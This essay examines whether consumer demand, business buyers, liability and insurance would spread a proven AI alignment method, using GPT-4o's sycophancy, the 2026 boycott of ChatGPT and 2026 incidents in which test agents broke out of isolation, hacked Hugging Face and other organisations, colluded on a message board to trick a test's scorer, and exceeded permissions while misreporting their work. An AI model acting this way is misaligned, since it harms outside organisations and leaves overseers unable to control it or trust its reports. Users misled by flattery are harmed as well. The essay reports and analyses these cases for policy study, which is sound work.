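# Would markets, courts and insurers make a proven AI alignment method standard?

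## The claim that buyers, courts and insurers would spread a proven method

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its designers or operators intend, even when it could get away with something else. A proven alignment method would be a technique with enough evidence behind it to convince informed outsiders that it works. Researchers have proposed many techniques, but none meets this standard today, and people who study the subject disagree about how hard it will be to find one that does.

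Some people who are optimistic about AI risk think that a proven alignment method would spread with little help. Customers would avoid products that lack it, and business buyers would demand it in their contracts. Courts would award damages against a company that left it out, and insurers would charge that company more or refuse to cover it. Few firms would want to be known for skipping it. On this view, the science is harder than getting companies to adopt the method, because they already have motives to do so.

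### Three things a method might deliver

Operator control means the system does what the person or organisation running it wants. A firm that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers wants the agent to pay the right ones, leave other accounts alone and report failed payments honestly. Almost every buyer wants this control and will often notice if it is missing.

Misuse safeguards are the training, filters or terms of use that stop a system from helping its operator do certain harmful things. Buyers disagree about what these safeguards should block. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses wants help with breaking in, which most other people would prefer the system to refuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a deeper problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model asked to write a persuasive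 email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harm lies in how the sender combines many innocent steps. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be elsewhere, such as in email scanning.

Catastrophic safety means that a system does not cause very large harm in rare situations. Buyers can hardly observe it, because ordinary use seldom reveals those situations. If a system fails disastrously once in ten million tasks, a customer who gives it ten thousand tasks has a 99.9% chance of never seeing the failure, and will sincerely recommend the product. If the failure depends on an opportunity that everyday work never offers, everyday work will never expose it. Many of the victims would also be neither buyers nor sellers of the system. Economists call harm to such people an externality.

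A method could achieve one of these without helping with the others. For example, a method that gave operators perfect control of an AI would also give a criminal operator a better tool.

### The argument in five steps

Optimists seldom write the whole argument out. In full it runs like this:

1. A method works.
2. People outside the developer can tell that it works, and can tell which companies use it.
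3. A developer who leaves it out loses sales, pays damages, pays higher insurance premiums or suffers in reputation.
4. That loss is larger than the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts by using the method.
5. All this holds for everyone able to build a dangerous system.

A single broken step is enough to leave dangerous systems without the method, and different optimists rest their case on different steps.

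*Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, addresses people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do) as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner thought society at large would not let them deploy a system that was widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Alignment could therefore turn out to be the "binding constraint" on deployment, and the solution would have to be clear enough for a consensus to form that it works.

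His model for this was covid. In February 2020 American society seemed to be paying no attention, and within weeks the country had locked down. He expected the response to AGI to be as clumsy and as intense, with pressure from the press, employees, company boards and the national security establishment. He thought this could happen without fear of extinction, because a company that cannot keep a future model from breaking the law will struggle to deploy it across the economy. In a footnote he added that a solution would be worth a great deal of money even if the lack of one blocked deployment in only half of possible futures.

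In the next footnote, Aschenbrenner asked whether alignment techniques that bring a competitive advantage would become trade secrets. Profit can give a company a reason to look for a method and also a reason to withhold it. The better an aligned product sells against unaligned ones, the more its maker loses by explaining to rivals how to build one. The maker might license the technique, or it might show outsiders convincing results and keep the technique secret. If it keeps the technique secret, competitors willing to accept the alignment tax can't buy it, and the method might not become standard.

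Other optimists put more weight on ordinary customers. Companies that ignore what customers want generally lose business to companies that don't, and the law limits what any of them can sell. Both pressures have already shaped commercial products such as GPT-4. These optimists see no reason for the pressures to stop, because they expect AI to improve gradually, with no single moment when a first general system becomes free of the market. But they grant that the pressures could weaken, because training the largest models is so expensive that few firms may compete, a government could take over development, and the owners of AI companies might become rich enough to care less about what customers think.

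The claim seems mostly right for operator control, but weaker for anything a customer cannot perceive. A system that appears to do good work, keeps the board happy and passes every audit that people can follow will satisfy many buyers whether or not it is aligned. Akash, a commenter on the copy of *Want to win the AGI race?* at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, agreed that safety has commercial value but thought that the market does not reward solving some safety problems, often the more speculative ones. Companies that solve only the problems that block a sale may fool themselves with systems that merely look safe. Another commenter replied that Aschenbrenner was not relying on consumers alone, since governments, the media and industry standards would bring in tests that are harder to fool than a customer is. The disagreement is over how fast governments and the public would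 react, and whether anyone can build such tests.

Akash was talking about research that companies would neglect. Once a proven method exists, the worry is instead that a competitor could sell a cheaper technique that makes a model seem just as agreeable, and customers would have no reason to pay for the proven one.

### How large is the tax?

How much pressure it takes to get a method adopted depends on what the method costs. Some alignment work pays for itself within a year, and its advocates call such gains "alignment windfalls", as opposed to alignment taxes. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones raters prefer. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, estimated that this made up 5–20% of the total cost of the instruction-following version of GPT-3. Developers had good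 reason to spend the money, since few companies would want to be associated with a model that gives harmful advice. An early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, for example, suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress.

Other alignment work looks more like a commercial disadvantage. Training an image model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs can lower its accuracy on normal ones. Checking a system for behaviour that never appears in training costs money and adds nothing customers will notice this quarter. Start-ups find this especially hard to justify because they plan only a few months ahead.

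Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026) that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one," because the techniques that make a system better at its tasks also make it do what people want. He compares the work to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash. They find a fault such as metal fatigue in an engine, start inspecting engines for it and move on to the next fault, often before anything has crashed. If Decker is right, the alignment tax is about zero, and the only companies without aligned systems will be those that are bad at building AI. He worries about what people will order obedient systems to do, a problem that operator control does not reduce.

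A reader replied under the post that training does not work this cleanly. When developers train a system to answer honestly or write secure code, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or taught it how they expect it to behave, because it would obey during a test in either case. The reader added that a company can always save money and release ahead of its competitors by not monitoring its AI, which is the problem known as the alignment tax. Another reader said the two sides disagree because Decker assumes current systems are aligned while his critics assume they are not, and each side expects the pattern it sees to continue. The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Decker's premise. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and as far as outside investigators could tell, those agents had gone through ordinary alignment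 training.

There is also something odd about the aviation example as evidence for adoption by default. In Decker's own telling the engine inspections are mandatory.

### Penalties for unsafe companies

Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious optimists. They expect people to keep control of AI mainly because of market forces, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo built a reputation for careful deployment and had the best safety outcomes of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes, lost its licence and was heading for closure in 2025. Uber eventually sold its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using customers as beta testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. "Market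 success has been strongly correlated with safety," they write, and they believe safety caused the success.

Four companies are a small sample, and the clearest penalty among them came from a regulator. Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its permission to drive, not because passengers compared crash statistics and switched to Waymo. The evidence has also become more mixed. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Tesla now runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas, while Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles in June 2026 and suspended highway driving. Waymo still has the best safety results, but the article relies on Waymo's data alone because no other operator publishes detailed enough figures. So outsiders have trouble ranking the companies even in an industry where the failures are car crashes on public roads.

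Narayanan and Kapoor give their own counter-example. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety in the algorithms that choose what users see, and they have not suffered for it as Cruise did. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still argue over what harm social media feeds do. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the automobile people did not consider safety the manufacturer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Preventing AI catastrophes fits neither case very well, because even if the harm were easy to attribute, a penalty imposed after the first catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

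Their historical examples are less encouraging than their case study. They report that companies in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and early aviation industries competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

Courts can also penalize AI companies, and a proven method would make a real difference there. Under negligence law, a company is liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that judges will keep this inquiry narrow. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving a heavy SUV justified the extra danger to everyone else. For AI, the equivalent would be whether the company had implemented well-established alignment techniques, and a method that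 experts accept as proven would probably qualify. Because the inquiry is narrow, a court would probably not consider whether the company should have built the system at all, even before such a method exists. Legal commentators in Lawfare agree that the prospect of tort judgments (court awards for wrongful harm) can push AI companies towards safer practice, but they call this role subsidiary and would probably prefer administrative regulation if they had to choose.

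In a 2026 online discussion, one participant roughly estimated how likely alignment is to be solved without unusual effort, a question related to whether markets, courts and insurers would spread a proven method. The participant gave a 15% chance that default training techniques are enough, 30% that market incentives close the gap where those techniques fall short, 20% that familiar government measures such as liability law, safety standards and audits close it where markets fall short, and 35% that something more unusual is needed. These figures add up to 100%, so they can be read as shares of all outcomes, with default techniques or market incentives sufficing in 45% of them.

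One objector questioned why customers would add so much, since researchers already have the strongest possible reason to avoid building something that kills them. Another thought that regulation, not the market, discourages harmful products, and that regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. Both objections have some merit. The estimate also combines finding a method with adopting it, and the pressures may not help equally with both. For example, a buyer who could never have paid to discover a technique can still insist on it once it is on sale.

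### When a developer would adopt

A single inequality can hold the various pressures. A developer who cares only about money adopts a proven method when

*C* < *S* + *P* + *D*

*C* is the alignment tax. *S* is the extra profit from sales that the method wins or keeps. It includes the effect of reputation, because a company with a bad reputation loses customers. *P* is the saving on insurance premiums. *D* is the reduction in the damages that the developer can expect to pay itself. It excludes damages that an insurer pays, since these already affect the premium.

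Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why each part of this claim might not hold. The standard view in law and economics is that the market, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to make safe products. They argue that all three look weaker for AI than for most industries.

The first factor is *S*. Customers reward safety when they can judge it, and Askell and colleagues doubt that they can. Passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and neural networks are even harder to inspect. Customers could wait to see how often a system fails, but they and bystanders would suffer those failures. Developers may also misjudge their own systems, and an overconfident developer sees little to gain from any precaution.

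*D* falls short for other reasons. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to pin on one company. Others could exceed what a company or its insurer can pay. Courts may not keep up if progress is very fast. Many harms also fall on third parties, as when a car's faulty brakes endanger pedestrians who never bought one. Liability law can make the company pay for such harms, but only if the victims can identify whom to sue, win and collect.

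*C* is larger than the bill for computing power and staff. Askell and colleagues also count lost performance (from a speed limit on a self-driving car, for example), products that a company decides not to build, and above all time. If the first company to market takes the largest share, a delay of a few months could cost more than everything else combined. Each company then has a reason to cut safety work to get ahead, and its rivals have a reason to follow. If they all do, they finish in about the same order as if none had, but with more dangerous products. The inequality can therefore fail for each company even though all of them would prefer that everyone adopt the method. Askell and colleagues think that drug companies, which also gain from being early, avoid this trap because regulation, liability and the market have together raised the minimum level of safety.

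They present this as a pessimistic scenario. Being first is not always an advantage, and latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also do not believe that companies care only about profit. Employees and managers generally prefer not to hurt people, and the inequality omits this preference from its right-hand side.

Suppose a method costs a developer $100 million a year, but brings in $40 million of extra profit, cuts insurance premiums by $10 million and saves $20 million in expected damages. The developer would lose $30 million a year by using the method, so it doesn't adopt it. Suppose the method would also prevent $500 million a year in expected harm to outsiders, who would never be compensated for it. A court or regulator could get the developer to adopt the method by making it pay for a little over $30 million of that harm. If the method cost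 $60 million instead, the developer would adopt it without further pressure. Weak incentives can therefore spread a cheap method, but developers will adopt an expensive one only if they have to pay for a large part of the harm to outsiders.

Evidence on *S* comes from how consumers reacted when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users in 2025, and how business customers reacted to the AI agent break-ins of 2026. *D* depends on lawsuits over chatbot harm, on how much a developer can pay, and on the indemnities in AI contracts, which are vendors' promises to cover certain customer losses. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed raising *D* through liability without proof of carelessness and through damages beyond compensation. Evidence on *P* comes from the long record of insuring against steam boiler accidents, electrical fires and nuclear plant accidents, and from the few years of AI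 insurance policies in 2025 and 2026.

The condition also has to hold for every developer and operator who could do serious damage. A military or intelligence service may reward a supplier for different qualities than a bank does, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates. People who download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and alter, often have no customers and no insurer. For a criminal, who also hopes to escape the courts, all three terms on the right may be close to zero. Only a method that costs nothing, or that makes the system more useful to him, would then meet the condition.

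## Consumer demand: the GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Customers reward an alignment method only if they notice and mind when a product lacks it. In 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT objected loudly when GPT-4o, its default model from May 2024 to August 2025, flattered them too much. That same year, some users fought to keep GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people.

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may agree with a false statement or approve of whatever the user has done. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from a study of such models. Someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer on the forum Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable"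 and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided any bins.

OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so a flattering model fails to do what its designers intend, even though its users may feel they are getting what they want.

### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. A model first learns from a large set of good answers. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores using several reward signals, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

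Giving user approval more weight in training can make a model more flattering, even if nobody at the company wants that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a tenth of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.63. If approval carries four-tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, and training makes flattery more common.

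Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### The April update

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. It sided with the users over the experts, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

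OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problems were clear enough that it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The new version had flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, reports that many users said the model was too flattering to use.

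Oddly, test users liked a version that the public rejected within days. OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right measurements to detect the problem. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked one reply, but constant praise may take a few days to become annoying. In its earlier post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

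The episode gives some support to the view that markets would make a proven alignment method standard. OpenAI corrected a product with hundreds of millions of users in less than a week, apparently without any court or regulator forcing it to. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality block a launch even when users in an A/B test liked the model. If OpenAI could have bought a proven method for preventing such problems at the time, it would have had strong reason to do so.

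But this was an easy case, because users could see the fault in ordinary conversation and OpenAI had a better version ready to restore, which kept the alignment tax small. OpenAI also did not mention any lost sales in its posts. It may have acted because of complaints, embarrassment or its own standards, and any of these could matter less if the remedy were expensive.

### The model that users wanted back

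On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among the new model's improvements. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

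These subscribers wanted the calmer version of GPT-4o that replaced the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months before. Even so, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, which is hard to separate from the warmth its defenders missed.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between August 2025 and March 2026. People described the value they had built up over long use of the model and why they found its replacements inadequate. Some also objected to how OpenAI handled the change. The sample includes only people who cared enough to use the hashtag, so it can't show how common these views were among ChatGPT's users.

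In September 2025, shortly after news of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would move some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Wu recounts that this safeguard became part of the controversy over GPT-4o. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

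OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates people's attachment to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, and most ChatGPT users do not pay. OpenAI said that feedback from the model's users had by then directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a friendly style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So a small group of customers kept the model available for six months and influenced its successors. This suggests that customers can change what AI companies do, although these customers were not asking for more safety.

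### What people reward when they cannot see the fault

The protests can't show whether people like sycophancy itself, because GPT-4o differed from GPT-5 in many ways. Experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) come closer to an answer. The researchers first gave 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal matters. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. When given posts from Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

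Cheng and colleagues then recruited 2,405 people in the United States for three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

People who received the flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The effect was smaller in the live conversations than in the imagined disputes, but willingness to repair the relationship was still about 10% lower. Recipients also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

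Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They were rewarding a fault they had not recognised. The April update failed because its flattery was crude enough for people to notice and dislike, and a subtler version might have kept users happy.

Consumers, then, punish faults they notice and dislike, but may reward faults they enjoy. A developer that adopted a method for making its model more honest might lose customers to a rival whose model was kinder about users' mistakes. In that case *S*, the extra profit from sales in the adoption condition, would be negative, and the savings from lower insurance premiums and expected damages would have to cover the lost profit as well as the cost of the method.

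These findings may not predict how customers behave, because Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do after a single exchange, not whether they renewed a subscription. Each participant in the live conversations used only one version of the chatbot, and someone who had tried both for a month might prefer the honest one. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral version, so part of the preference may have been for a chatbot that did not criticize them. A tactful, honest model might therefore lose fewer customers than one as critical as the version tested.

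Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and recommend that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. OpenAI's new tests show that a company can start checking for sycophancy without such a rule. But the company sets its own pass mark, and outsiders can't easily tell how much flattery it has left in to please users.

### Customers who left on principle

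Some consumers do leave a chatbot for reasons unrelated to how well it serves them. A campaign called QuitGPT began in late January 2026. Its organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated $25 million to a political group supporting President Trump, and that the US immigration agency used a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT. By mid-February more than 17,000 people had signed up, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. One of those who cancelled, a software developer in Singapore, was already frustrated with the chatbot's coding and meandering answers when the donation prompted the decision to leave.

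The boycott grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after its rival Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate. New US downloads fell by 13% that day, while those of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose by 51%. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

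The losses were probably smaller than these percentages make them sound. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people who deleted the app. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, and its worldwide daily users rose by 3% on 2 March. QuitGPT claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this total included people who had only promised to stop or had shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. Most of the people who left had free accounts, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, so OpenAI lost less revenue than the number of departures might suggest.

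The effect faded, though not completely. Deletions of the ChatGPT app were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since ChatGPT had more users than in 2025. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March to 2.91%, according to Statcounter data reported by TechRadar (2026). It fell to 2.66% in April, so Claude kept most of its gain for at least a month.

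Claude's paying customers increased by about 75% between January and June, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). *Pathways to AGI* (2026) had already treated the surge in March as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed. It is hard to know how much the boycott contributed, because The New Consumer (2026) found that spending on Claude had begun to climb around the end of 2025, before the campaign started. ChatGPT was also losing market share by then. Its share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to figures reported by Fortune (2026), and Google's Gemini gained much of the difference.

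The boycott also concerned a contract and political donations, which people could understand from a headline. Customers did not have to judge whether Claude was better aligned than ChatGPT, and few of them could have. They would react the same way to a missing alignment method only if someone they trusted told them which companies had left it out.

If that happened, many paying customers could move quickly. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that has not yet been peer reviewed. It estimates that only 20–45% of a provider's paying customers are still subscribed a year later. The records do not show why people leave, but switching increased around major model releases. These customers could reward a company for adopting a proven method, but they could also leave if the method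 delayed the company's next model by a few months.

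## Business customers and reputation: the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Businesses have stronger reasons than consumers to insist on an aligned product. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may enjoy a flattering answer, but a firm gains nothing from an AI agent (a system that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps) that exceeds its instructions. The firm has to restore any customer records the agent deletes, and if the agent breaks into a supplier's network, the firm has to explain the break-in to the supplier and perhaps to a court.

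Firms are also more likely than consumers to see a rare fault. A bank that runs ten million tasks a year has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million tasks, and it employs people to investigate failures and raise them with the vendor. If any buyers can make a proven alignment method standard, business customers should be able to.

In 2026 business customers had good reason to want a proven alignment method, because agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in running the agents.

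### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and meant to keep them off the internet during the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

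OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI risk. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Going by the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

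OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into three organisations and, in the worst case, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up had left the connection open. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first review had missed.

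Another incident that became public in September was closer to ordinary office work. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that the agent opened private files as well as public ones, though the Australian authorities said that these held no individual's personal data. OpenAI found the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A consultancy could easily give an agent the same task, and it would then have to explain any break-in.

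OpenAI's commercial products already had safeguards that would have helped in July. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company had not switched them on for those tests. One of its teams had also seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not understand what this meant.

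Some of this had a reason, since a company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to remove the filters that stop it from doing dangerous things. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, which OpenAI now requires in such tests. The company seems to have protected what customers were buying and left gaps in what they didn't see. A proven alignment method might spread just as unevenly. If it changed the model during training, it would protect every copy of that model, inside the company and out. But a developer that adopted the method to please customers might still leave it out of research models it never intends to sell, and a research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

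### Why the companies slowed down

Both companies gave up time and money after the break-ins. If customers forced them to, that is strong evidence for the optimists' view that markets would make a proven alignment method standard. But the companies mostly gave other reasons.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company attributed these decisions to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical.

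OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. That figure is for monitoring models, not aligning them, but it gives an idea of how much a developer will commit to safety when it is worried enough. OpenAI doesn't mention customers among its reasons. It had its own motive, because the agents had taken over one of its research clusters. It may also have feared for its reputation or expected trouble from Congress. Companies seldom admit to such motives in public, so their absence from the announcement is only weak evidence against them.

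A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training that should have been working offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that the run went on for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models, and blocked them from using tools, until it had better precautions. OpenAI's own monitoring prompted this pause, but the company was also under far more public pressure than in July, and nobody outside it can say how long the pause would have been without that pressure.

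Anthropic stopped outside partners from running hacking tests on its unreleased models and, for several weeks, suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. It told reporters it needed the time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some of its most expensive measures came earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. In April Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

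Customer anger over the July disclosures can't have caused measures that Anthropic took in April. Anthropic says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was good enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it. On that account, the company was protecting its own property and had reason to act without pressure from customers. Its staff may also have pressed for action. By the end of August, many employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter asking the industry to coordinate on a slower pace, although Anthropic does not connect the letter with its pauses.

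OpenAI's decision at the end of September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the one that best fits the optimists' argument. The company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain added that the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users.

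A business would have discovered these faults quickly and been furious about them, but it would also have liked some of what came with them. According to Mint, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within bounds. So the alignment tax here was partly a loss of something customers want, and OpenAI accepted it. No customer had used the model yet, so customers could have influenced the decision only because OpenAI expected them to object. Markets often work this way, with companies fixing problems before customers complain. But Jain's explanation refers to the company's own standards, and the decision came within days of the September pause, so any division of the credit would be a guess.

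Regulators had done little in public by then. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. CBS News says the probe began in the summer. Axios has reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, in which case the attack cannot have prompted it. In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). All the pauses came before the subpoenas. The companies may have known about the probe and wanted to look careful, but neither gave it as a reason.

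The subpoenas could still matter to buyers later. They cover marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If regulators punish companies for false claims about safety, customers will have more reason to believe the claims companies still make.

### What business customers asked for

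A dispute over data retention shows more clearly what large buyers demand. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep business customers' data for 30 days. It wanted its monitors to connect suspicious activity across many sessions, because a thief with a stolen password can send requests that look harmless individually. Many customers understood the purpose but could not easily accept the terms, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic gave way on 1 September, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presents the change as a response to their concerns.

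Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new arrangement, which the company designed with more than 100 customers. Its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank classed as important to the global financial system. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring continues, but its alerts go to the customer's staff and no Anthropic employee needs to look. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers had objected only to who did the review.

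Large buyers can evidently get an AI company to redesign a safety measure within months. Competition probably helped, since OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Buyers would tolerate the redesigned safeguard, and one customer said that it could now use AI in sensitive areas of the business. In the adoption condition, *S* is positive here because the safety measure wins sales.

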